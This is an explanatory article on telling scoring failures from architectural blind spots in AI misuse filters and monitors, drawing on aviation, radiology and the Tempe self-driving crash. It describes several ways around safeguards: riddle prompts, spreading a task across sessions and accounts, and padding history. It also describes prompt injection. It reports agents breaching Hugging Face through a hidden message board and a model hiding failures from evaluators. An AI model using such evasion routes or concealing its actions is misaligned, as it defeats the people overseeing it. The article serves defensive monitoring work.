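# Telling a scoring failure from an architectural blind spot in AI safety systems

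## Two ways a safety check can miss a harm

Companies that offer AI models to the public put safety checks around them. A content filter scans messages for forbidden requests, and a misuse classifier looks for people who want help with crimes. A monitor watches for dangerous actions by an agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks by running code or opening web pages. These are all safety components, meaning any filter, classifier, monitor or human review step meant to flag or block harm.

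Every safety component lets some harm through. When one does, the engineers who run it need to know whether it scored its input wrongly or lacked the evidence to detect the harm. They can address a scoring failure by improving the scoring method or changing the threshold, but if evidence was missing, they need to change the input or add a check elsewhere in the system.

### The parts of a safety component

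A safety component scores one item at a time: a message, a whole conversation, or a single action by an agent. Its view of the item is all the information it receives at the moment of scoring. A judge, which may be a language model, a small statistical classifier, a hand-written rule or a person, turns the view into a score, usually a number that rises with suspicion. The component flags items that score at or above a threshold and lets the rest pass. A person or another system then has to respond to the flag by blocking the reply, closing the account or sending the case to a reviewer.

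*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) divides a monitor in much the same way, into a view, a scoring function and a threshold. It adds a cadence, which determines which messages the monitor scores. The simplest monitor in the paper receives only the agent's current message, while others receive the whole conversation up to that point.

Engineers easily overlook what information a judge was given, since its score doesn't show what was missing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An earlier defence against people seeking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, which it read without the prompt. Attackers got around it by asking for answers in riddles. A reply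 about capturing "winter's breath" looks harmless without the prompt, whose clues point to hydrochloric acid.

The Anthropic team replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Their existing prompt classifier could do this with no special training. Hired attackers then found serious vulnerabilities at about half the old rate (2 in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000), though both counts are small. The new arrangement also used a larger model to check the replies, so the improvement can't all be attributed to reading the prompt and reply together.

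### Two invented misses

Suppose a chatbot company runs a filter that scores every incoming message from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. A user asks for a copy of a particular bank's login page that forwards any passwords typed into it. The filter scores the message 0.3, and the chatbot builds the page, even though anyone who read the message would know the page was for stealing passwords.

Another user asks how to make a web form send its contents to an email address. The filter scores the question 0.02 and lets it pass, which is correct for the question alone. But in separate sessions, the same account has asked for a replica of a bank's login page, supposedly for a site migration, and for an email that tells customers to reset their passwords. Together, the three answers make a phishing kit. The filter checks each message on its own, so it can't take the other sessions into account.

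Retraining can fix the first of these. The company labels the password request as harmful, adds a few hundred variations and retrains the judge, after which the message might score 0.8. Few innocent people ask for strangers' bank passwords, so the change causes few false alarms.

Retraining can't separate harmful from harmless uses of the web-form question, because web developers ask it all the time in the same words. The judge receives only the text, so the same text gets the same score, or the same spread of scores if the judge has some randomness. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question in a month and one of them is assembling a phishing kit. Retraining can push all 1,000 above the threshold or leave all 1,000 below it. A larger model can't pick out that one person either, because the text doesn't contain the fact that sets them apart. A filter that also received the account's other sessions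 would have a chance of identifying them.

### Recall, false-positive rate and the threshold

Two ratios describe how well a component performs: recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of innocent items it flags. The table gives invented counts for the chatbot company's filter on 100 harmful and 10,000 innocent messages, at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, allowed | Innocent, flagged | Innocent, allowed | Recall | False-positive rate |
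|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 9,950 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 90 | 10 | 300 | 9,700 | 90% | 3% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches ten more harmful messages, including the password request, but also flags 250 more innocent ones. The web-form question, which scores 0.02, still gets through. Recall counts both kinds of miss the same way, so it can't be used alone to tell which kind a component makes.

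Accuracy is misleading here. A filter that flagged nothing would classify 10,000 of these 10,100 messages correctly, or 99%, while missing all 100 harmful ones. Google's machine-learning course warns about this problem. Harm is usually much rarer in live traffic than in this table, so even a small false-positive rate can mean that most flags are on innocent people.

For this reason engineers tend to decide first how many false alarms they can accept, and then measure recall at that limit. The limits vary a lot. Pramod and colleagues allow a false alarm rate of up to 10% in their benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in the comparison above to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

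### The same two misses in experiments

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured something close to the password example by writing each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, with the aim unchanged. The model under test, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they only hinted at the aim. With its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads only the text of the request, flagged 99% of the blunt versions but only 40% of the indirect ones, which the model answered far more often.

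Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on the rewrites, together with harmless requests rewritten the same way. Recall on the requests that the model would answer rose from 0.24 to 0.89. The classifier still received only text, so the evidence it needed had been in the text before retraining. Retraining can also make a classifier less strict. Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model and retrained it, and the classifier now triggers on many fewer harmless requests.

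The nearest experiment to the web-form example is in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026). They split the making of a phishing kit into five jobs, such as drafting a password-reset email or removing a "demo" banner from a copied login page, and gave each job to a fresh AI session. They also built a similar attack for an incendiary device. They then compared detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model in each. Recall was 44.6% when the detector read one session at a time, and 72.0% when it received the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history. Their own method, which keeps a running list of the harmful components each user has obtained, reached 75.0%. The rise from 44.6% to 72.0% is cleaner evidence for the effect of showing the detector more of the user's history, because the running list also changes the task given to the model.

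### Four kinds of miss

The password request is a *scoring failure*, a miss that happens when the view contained enough evidence but the judge's score or threshold was wrong. The web-form question is a *blind spot*, a miss that happens when the view, by design, did not contain enough evidence for any judge to separate the harm from innocent items at an acceptable false-positive rate.

A harm can also get past a component that has a good judge and an ample view. In a *coverage failure* the component did not run on the item at all. In a *response failure* it raised an alarm and nobody acted in time. (Engineers in other industries sort missed hazards along comparable lines.)

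A gap in coverage can be very large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 contractors produced some 133 million exchanges on the platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. A classifier that judged biology better would not have closed the gap, because the same setting would have switched it off.

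The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates a failed response. OpenAI's agents carried it out during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test could go on. According to OpenAI's own account, an internal team had noticed activity on the board in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related incident on July 5.

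Whether a response counts as a failure depends on what people expected of it. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI detected a user's account and banned it eight months before the user carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI did not tell the police, and its chief executive has since apologized for that. OpenAI acted on the detection, so the dispute is over whether a ban was enough.

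### Blindness as a matter of degree

The invented web-form question is an extreme case because its harmful and innocent versions have identical text. Real attacks usually differ at least slightly from innocent requests. The per-session detector in *Magnet* should have missed attacks that no single session reveals, but it caught 44.6% of them.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack that spreads a hacking task over many user accounts. They call monitors that read one conversation at a time "structurally blind" to it. They also built a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts and judges them together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 85.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. The monitor they call blind could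 match that recall, but only at a false-positive rate of 9.01%.

Part of the explanation is that an attack has many fragments, each carrying weak evidence. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. Suppose an attack has 20 fragments and each has a 5% chance of being refused. If those chances are independent, the probability of catching the attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An innocent user who asks many slightly odd questions accumulates the same sort of risk, so false alarms rise too.

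Calling a component blind therefore means little unless we specify the harm, the component's view, and the false-positive rate. The ordinary monitor could catch most of these attacks for a service willing to refuse nine in every hundred innocent conversations. Few services could accept that, and at a false-positive rate of 1.47% the ordinary monitor's recall fell to 55%, compared with 65.8% for the grouping monitor. For a given view and false-positive rate, there is a statistical limit on the recall any judge can reach, and a "blind spot" is a case where that limit is too low to be useful.

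Giving a safety check more context raises the limit on what it can detect but doesn't remove that limit. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a defence that reads a user's last several queries, fewer than 100, to find harmful tasks spread over innocent-looking questions. Attackers can defeat it by padding their history with harmless prompts, because the defence can't see anything older than those last queries.

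### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The score is a poor guide to what went wrong. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a miss in which a language model, Kimi K3, served as the classifier. It scored a harmful request 55 out of 100 and the AI's harmful help 50, against thresholds of 63 and 73. The saved output contains no explanation, and the paper notes that the example does not establish the cause, so these scores don't show that the classifier came close to recognizing the harm. Lower thresholds would have caught both items, but whether lowering them would have been sensible depends on how many harmless items score in the fifties and sixties.

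A team that mistakes a blind spot for a scoring failure spends money on judges that can't help. Larger judges cost more for every item they check. The one that Cunningham and colleagues used on Claude's replies made their system about 50% more expensive to run, though they benefited from it. A larger judge wouldn't help the chatbot company with its web-form problem, and the company might make things worse. If it labels that question as harmful and retrains the filter, the filter will learn to flag ordinary questions from web developers.

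The opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary redesign. To read across sessions, a company has to store users' histories, link them to the right person and search them fast enough to act, which raises privacy questions. Sometimes a new threshold would have been enough. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents a detector for attempts to trick AI models into ignoring their rules, reports that changing only the threshold raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. (F1 is an average of recall and precision, the share of flags that are correct.) *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested safety classifiers on South-East Asian languages and found that two of them did best with a threshold near 0.1, far below the usual 0.5.

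Those gains may shrink in live use. F1 depends on how common harm is in the test set, which is why Pramod and colleagues avoid it, and a threshold that works on a benchmark full of attacks may cause too many false alarms in a real service. Changing the threshold also doesn't fix every scoring failure. Karne loosened the thresholds of four text classifiers until they flagged 10% of innocent prompts, but the classifiers still let through more than a third of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly and answered when worded more softly.

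Sometimes the fault is in the judge's instructions. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in an email or web page that the agent will read. One monitor received the entire conversation and rated the intent behind the tasks in it. It scored 0.52 at ranking harmful conversations above innocent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.985 when it was given the same conversation but told to rate the agent's actions instead. An engineer who saw only the first score could easily have concluded that the monitor lacked some vital input.

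## How safety engineers classify missed hazards

Aviation, medicine and the car industry have classified missed hazards for decades, and several of their schemes distinguish missing information from bad judgment. None of the schemes fits an AI filter exactly, because they deal with pilots, radiologists and braking systems, but an engineer can use them to write a usable list of questions.

### Hazards built into the design

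In *Human error*, Reason (2000) separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a patient or a machine, such as slips, memory lapses and broken rules. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers leave in a system, often years before an accident. Examples include understaffing, unworkable procedures and unreliable alarms.

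Reason, a psychologist, pictures a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm gets through when the holes in several slices line up. Latent conditions create the longer-lasting holes. Reason argues that engineers can find these conditions before an accident, but that the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

Reason's division between active failures and latent conditions doesn't match the one between scoring failures and blind spots. A filter that reads one message at a time has a lasting hole that anyone can find by reading the design. The training data and threshold that let the bank-password request through also came from engineers' earlier decisions. An automated filter has no human operator to commit an active failure, so in Reason's terms both misses come from latent conditions.

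The car industry's standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when a car works exactly as built (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It is often called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO attributes the hazards in ISO 21448 to functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of what engineers built. For instance, a car may be unable to perceive its surroundings, or its software may cope badly with unusual sensor readings. ISO adds that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

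A filter specified to read single messages has an insufficient specification if a harm is spread over several sessions. A filter that scores the password request 0.3 has insufficient performance. These categories only roughly match blind spots and scoring failures, because a camera with too short a range is also a performance problem, even though it leaves the software without the evidence. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, but many of the people whom AI filters miss are trying to get past them. An AI team can therefore borrow the idea of a hazard without a fault but will need something else to deal with attackers.

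### Missing information and mistaken beliefs

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control in her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Her book *Engineering a Safer World* includes a method based on STAMP, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). STPA starts from a loop in which a controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from sensors. The controller also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process.

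A controller can follow its rules correctly and still cause an accident if its process model, the information it holds about the system it controls, is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brake controller does nothing after touchdown because its process model still represents the aircraft as being in the air. An analyst then has to explain why the model was wrong. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a signal filter may have delayed the wheel-speed reading, or a sensor may have failed.

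A sensor can work correctly and still lead to a wrong result. When an aircraft's wheels lock during braking, the wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero, and the controller may treat the aircraft as stopped while it is still moving down the runway.

Leveson and Thomas trace missing feedback from the controller back to its source. The information may have been lost after the sensor sent it, the sensor may have detected it but not sent it, or it may never have reached the sensor. The design may also lack the sensor or feedback entirely, as with a filter that can't read other sessions. A better controller would not help in any of these cases. A lost signal calls for a bug fix, but a missing sensor calls for a redesign.

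The loop can also fail through bad judgment. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) marks wrong or missing inputs, a wrong process model and flawed decision-making at separate points on a diagram of the loop. Engineers can often inspect a brake controller's process model because someone wrote it as a set of variables. They usually can't do that with a language model that scores messages, so it makes sense to treat an AI monitor's process model and decision rule together as the judge.

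### How often the information is missing

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots, divides awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley used this division to classify errors in US aviation incident reports. About 76% of the errors were failures of perception, 20% of understanding and 3% of prediction.

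The perception errors include several different problems. In 13% of all errors, the data were not available to the pilot. In another 11% the data were hard to detect, and in 35% the pilot had the data but didn't look at them. The remaining perception errors came from misreading or forgetting. The largest group involved instruments that pilots already had, but a reader might have concluded that cockpits needed more instruments if Jones and Endsley had reported only the 76%.

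Radiology has comparable figures. In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) studied delayed diagnoses in 656 examinations at a US Army medical centre and found 1,269 errors. Their classification scheme is now the most widely used in the field. In *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) regrouped its classes by the stage of information processing at which the error occurred. The table uses their grouping.

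| Stage | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Finding lay outside the main area of the image | 7% |
| Data | Reader did not consult earlier examinations | 5% |
| Data | Examination technique was inadequate | 2% |
| Data | Patient's history was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| Detection | Reader missed a visible finding | 42% |
| Detection | Reader stopped looking after finding something else | 22% |
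| Detection | Reader relied too much on an earlier report | 6% |
| Interpretation | Reader reasoned badly about a finding | 9% |
| Interpretation | Reader lacked the knowledge to interpret it | 3% |
| Interpretation | Reader gave too much weight to a harmless finding | 1% |
| Communication | Correct result did not reach the doctor | 0% |

By this count, data problems make up 16% of the errors, detection 70% and interpretation 13%. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) gives 82% for missed visible findings, about twice the figure in the table. Both figures are correct because Sorantin and colleagues divide by the number of cases, Iannessi and colleagues divide by the number of errors, and the average case contained almost two errors. An AI team that counts its own misses needs to state whether it is dividing by cases or errors.

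The result also depends on how the cases were collected. They came from conferences at which radiologists reviewed problem cases, according to Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Such conferences are good at finding errors in reading images, but less likely to find that a patient had the wrong scan or that a doctor's contact details were out of date. *Systemic Error in Radiology* (2017) argues that the profession underrates failures like the last two. The 0% for communication therefore doesn't mean that radiologists' messages always reach their recipients.

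Radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 of the 656 cases, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. Extra clinical information can also make little difference. Brady describes a 1997 experiment in which five radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical information and then, five months later, with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but some of that gain may have come from practice, because the readings with extra information always came second.

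### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record from the car's computer. The system reported no sensor failures on that trip.

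The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

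| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
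| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Several seconds of positions would have shown something crossing the road. A single position without a speed can't distinguish a person walking from a person standing still. Each change of classification therefore discarded evidence that the sensors had already collected, and a better path predictor couldn't have recovered it from the same input.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had not changed and the software used her recent positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. Misclassifying her therefore led the software both to discard her earlier positions and to assume the wrong goal.

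Whether this was a blind spot or a scoring failure depends on where we draw the edge of the component. It was a scoring failure for the whole car, which had the evidence and evaluated it wrongly, but a blind spot for the path predictor, because the design didn't give it the earlier positions. The narrower description is more useful to someone choosing a repair. AI monitors can have the same problem if one model summarizes a long conversation and another scores the summary, because the second can't use any detail that the first left out.

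The lost seconds mattered because the software was set to slow the car by at most 7 metres per second every second, and it had to build up to that gradually. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down toward where she kept her phone.

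The car also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system from Volvo, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, which was a coverage failure. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system was switched off because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

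After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber said the revised system would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber had made many other changes by then, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

### Five questions to ask about a miss

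The following list combines these schemes and traces the evidence from its origin to the response. The last column applies the list to Tempe.

| Question | If the answer is no | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the evidence exist when the component had to decide? | Blind spot that no extra input can fix; check again later, or ask for new evidence | Yes, she was already crossing |
| 2. Did any part of the system record it? | Blind spot; add a sensor or a log | Yes, from 5.6 seconds before impact |
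| 3. Did the component run, and did the evidence reach it? | Coverage failure if it didn't run; blind spot if the design left the evidence out | No, the path predictor lost her earlier positions and Volvo's braking was off |
| 4. Did the judge weigh the evidence correctly? | Scoring failure | No, the software never classified her as a pedestrian |
| 5. Did anyone act on the alarm in time? | Response failure | No, the alarm left 0.2 seconds |

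The first three questions split up what Jones and Endsley called "data not available." The split matters in the invented phishing case because the fix depends on when the user asks the web-form question. If the user asks it before requesting the copied login page and the password email, the evidence doesn't exist yet, so giving the filter the account's history wouldn't help. The company would have to check again after the later requests. If the user asks it last, the evidence exists and may be in the company's logs, so giving the filter the history could work.

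Sometimes the system is designed to show the judge the evidence but a fault removes it, as when a bug cuts off the end of a long conversation. The judge lacks the evidence, just as it would with a blind spot, but the team needs to fix the bug rather than redesign what the judge is shown.

An engineer should answer the remaining questions even after the first "no". After the Tempe crash, an engineer who stopped at the third question would have restored the pedestrian's tracking history but left the software unable to recognize a jaywalker. The fourth question also needs care, because a judge can weigh weak evidence correctly and still let the harm through.

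For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could fake, block or tamper with the information. This covers some of what ISO 21448 leaves out. An attacker may split a job across accounts so that no single check receives all the evidence, or reword a blunt request in the hope that the judge will misread it. After the team fixes one of these weaknesses, attackers may switch to the other.

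### Disagreement and hindsight

Two engineers can study the same miss and put it in different classes. In the radiology table, for example, Iannessi and colleagues count a finding outside the main area of the image as a data problem. Sorantin and colleagues describe the same class as findings away from the focus of the image, such as at its edge. The reader had the finding on the screen, so we could just as well call it a failure of detection. Moving this one class would cut the share of data problems from 16% to 9%.

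The published counts don't show how common such disagreements were, because two radiologists classified the original cases by consensus and recorded only their final answer for each.

A team can measure the problem by asking two people to classify the same misses separately, but the raw rate of agreement can overstate how consistent they are. Suppose each person calls 80 of 100 misses scoring failures and the other 20 blind spots, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 20 misses that each person called blind spots, they would agree on only 10.

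Clearer written rules should help, but it is better to treat the label as a guess and test it by changing the judge or its input to see whether the component then catches the harm. These experiments don't settle every dispute, but they give the two engineers evidence to discuss besides their opinions.

Hindsight is harder to deal with because it biases everyone in the same direction. Brady cites a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from women who later turned out to have breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they didn't know the outcome, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. In about a third of the mammograms, then, evidence seemed visible only to reviewers who knew the answer.

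The same thing can happen with AI misses. An engineer who knows that an account went on to build a phishing kit may find its earlier question about web forms suspicious, and so blame the judge for a miss that a blind spot caused. The remedy is to mix the missed items with innocent ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. Without the innocent items, a reviewer who flags everything would seem to have found evidence in every miss.

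Blind review also has limits. In another study that Brady describes, three radiologists reread 60 scans, half of which they had reported before. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. A reviewer who catches a miss on one blind reading may not catch it on the next, so a team needs several readings before it concludes that the evidence was plain.

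### The trouble with a single root cause

The NTSB named the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight. Someone who read only the probable cause might conclude that Uber needed a more careful operator.

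A common test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. In the Tempe crash, more than one factor passes this test. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo's system would probably have prevented it, if the simulations are right. The test can identify changes that would have helped, but it can't single out one as the real cause.

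Leveson and Thomas object even to a list of causes, because it doesn't show how the causes combine. They recommend writing out a scenario instead. For Tempe, the scenario might be that the software kept dropping the pedestrian's history, so it recognized the danger late. The delay before braking then used up most of the remaining time, while an operator who had come to rely on the automation was looking down. A tally with one mark for "software" and one for "operator" would not show that each step made the next one more dangerous.

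Assigning each miss to only one class also loses information. Kim and Mansfield's 656 cases contained 1,269 errors, so recording only one error per case would have left out almost half of them.

Sorting misses is still useful in practice, because a team with hundreds of them can't write a full scenario for each one and must decide where to spend its time. Reason, who firmly opposes blaming individuals, also says that mishaps fall into recurring patterns, which people can find only by collecting and analysing the mishaps. A sensible compromise is to allow several labels per miss, count every label, and write scenarios for the most serious cases.

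The search for earlier causes has no natural stopping point. The NTSB went from the operator to Uber's management and then to the state government. An engineer who maintains a filter can reasonably stop at the changes the team can make and pass the rest to someone with more authority. After Tempe, Uber made its software keep each object's history, let it brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

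## Collecting the misses and checking that the component ran

The five questions start from a miss that someone has already found. A safety component can't list its own misses, because it scored each one as harmless. Its records can at most help find inputs that scored fairly close to the threshold, such as the password request, which scored 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5. An engineer who collects only these will never find the web-form question, which scored 0.02. Nearly every miss in the collection will look like a scoring failure, and the team will conclude that it needs a better judge.

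### Where to look for misses

Outsiders helped to expose several misses in 2026. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's later technical report describes how its staff connected the break-in to OpenAI's own agents. An alert on July 19 led them to files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the theft.

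The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of a different problem from an outside tip in April 2026. A few data-labeling contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also overlooked break-ins by its own models during cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

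Victims and outsiders are more likely to report harms that they notice and can trace to an AI system. A bank customer who loses money to the phishing kit will probably call the bank, and neither may ever learn that a chatbot wrote the email.

A random sample of ordinary traffic avoids that bias, but harm is so rare that the sample has to be large. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to read 10,000 messages to expect to find one. Finding nothing is also weak evidence, because even if 1 message in 1,000 were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would contain no harm about 5% of the time. A company can get more from its reviewers by sampling heavily from risky traffic, such as accounts it later banned, and weighting the results to correct for that. It shouldn't use the filter's own score to pick that traffic, because reviewers would then see very few of the low-scoring messages where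 blind spots are.

Covert audits solve the problem of rarity by having staff send test attacks through the live service without warning the people who run it. The staff know how many attacks they sent, so they can measure recall directly. They can also see whether an alert reached anyone. The results apply only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

The remaining option is to run a second detector over the same traffic. It can read everything, which reviewers can't, but it will find blind spots only if it receives information that the first detector lacked.

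### Labels that inherit a blind spot

A reviewer then has to decide which of the collected items are harmful. A reviewer who reads messages one at a time will mark the web-form question as harmless, for the same reason the filter did.

Suppose the chatbot company's traffic contains 100 harms, of which 80 are visible in a single message and 20 are spread over several sessions. Reviewers who see single messages label only the 80 as harmful. If the filter flags 72 of those and none of the other 20, the company measures a recall of 90%, but the true recall is 72%. The other 20 don't count as misses because the reviewers labeled them harmless. Hiring more reviewers won't help if they also see only single messages, since they may agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about all 20.

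In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a version of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. They model evaluators who see only part of what the AI did and have to guess the rest. In one example, an agent installs software and hides the error messages, so evaluators who read the output think the installation went well. Lang and colleagues prove that training on such judgments can favour a model that hides its failures over one that does the job properly, because it rewards behaviour that looks good in the part people can see.

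Only part of this argument applies to filters, because a filter doesn't hide anything from the people who label its data. But the people a filter is meant to stop do have a reason to hide evidence, and labels based only on the filter's input will reward them for hiding it.

Each item needs two labels from different reviewers. One reviewer decides whether the item was harmful, using everything the company knows, including the account's history and what happened later. The other sees only the input the component received and decides whether it contained evidence of harm. The first label identifies the misses, and the second helps show whether each miss was a scoring failure or an architectural blind spot.

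### Estimating how many harms nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. The method also works with two detectors.

Suppose detector A flags 80 harms and detector B flags 50, with 40 in common. B caught 40 of A's 80, so B seems to catch about half of all harms. If B's 50 are half of the total, the total is 100. As a formula:

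estimated total = (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both = (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

Together the detectors found 90 different harms (80 + 50 − 40), which leaves an estimated 10 that neither found. This estimate is rough, since a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 90 to 109 for the total, or 0 to 19 unseen harms. Reviewers have to remove false alarms before making the estimate, because a harmless item flagged by only one detector would inflate the total.

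The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to catch a harm whether or not A caught it. Two detectors that read the same text usually violate this assumption, because both catch blunt requests more easily than veiled ones. The table keeps the true total at 100 and changes only the overlap.

| Flagged by both | Different harms found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
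| 32 | 98 | 125 | 27 | 2 |
| 40 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 48 | 82 | 83 | 1 | 18 |

With an overlap of 48, the team would think it had found nearly every harm when it had missed 18. The top row has the opposite error, which can happen when the two detectors specialize in different kinds of harm.

A shared blind spot is worse because it doesn't change the overlap. The method can only count harms that each detector had some chance of catching. Suppose the traffic also contains another 100 harms, each spread over several sessions. Both detectors read one message at a time, so they miss all of these and still flag 80 and 50, with 40 in common. The estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200, and 110 harms remain unseen instead of 10.

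A second source with a different view, such as a monitor that reads whole accounts, gives a better estimate. A random sample that reviewers label with full information is better still, because a harm's characteristics don't affect its chance of being sampled. When two sources are likely to catch the same easy cases, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

### Rebuilding what the component received

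Once the team has confirmed a miss, the first step is to check the logs to see whether the component ran on the item, what it received, and where its output went. This takes less work than testing a new judge and can make that test unnecessary.

The engineer needs the exact text that reached the judge, which may differ from the conversation the user saw. The service may have cut off the beginning of a long conversation, dropped an attachment, or replaced earlier messages with a summary. The engineer also needs to know which version of the judge and which threshold were in use at the time, because either may have changed.

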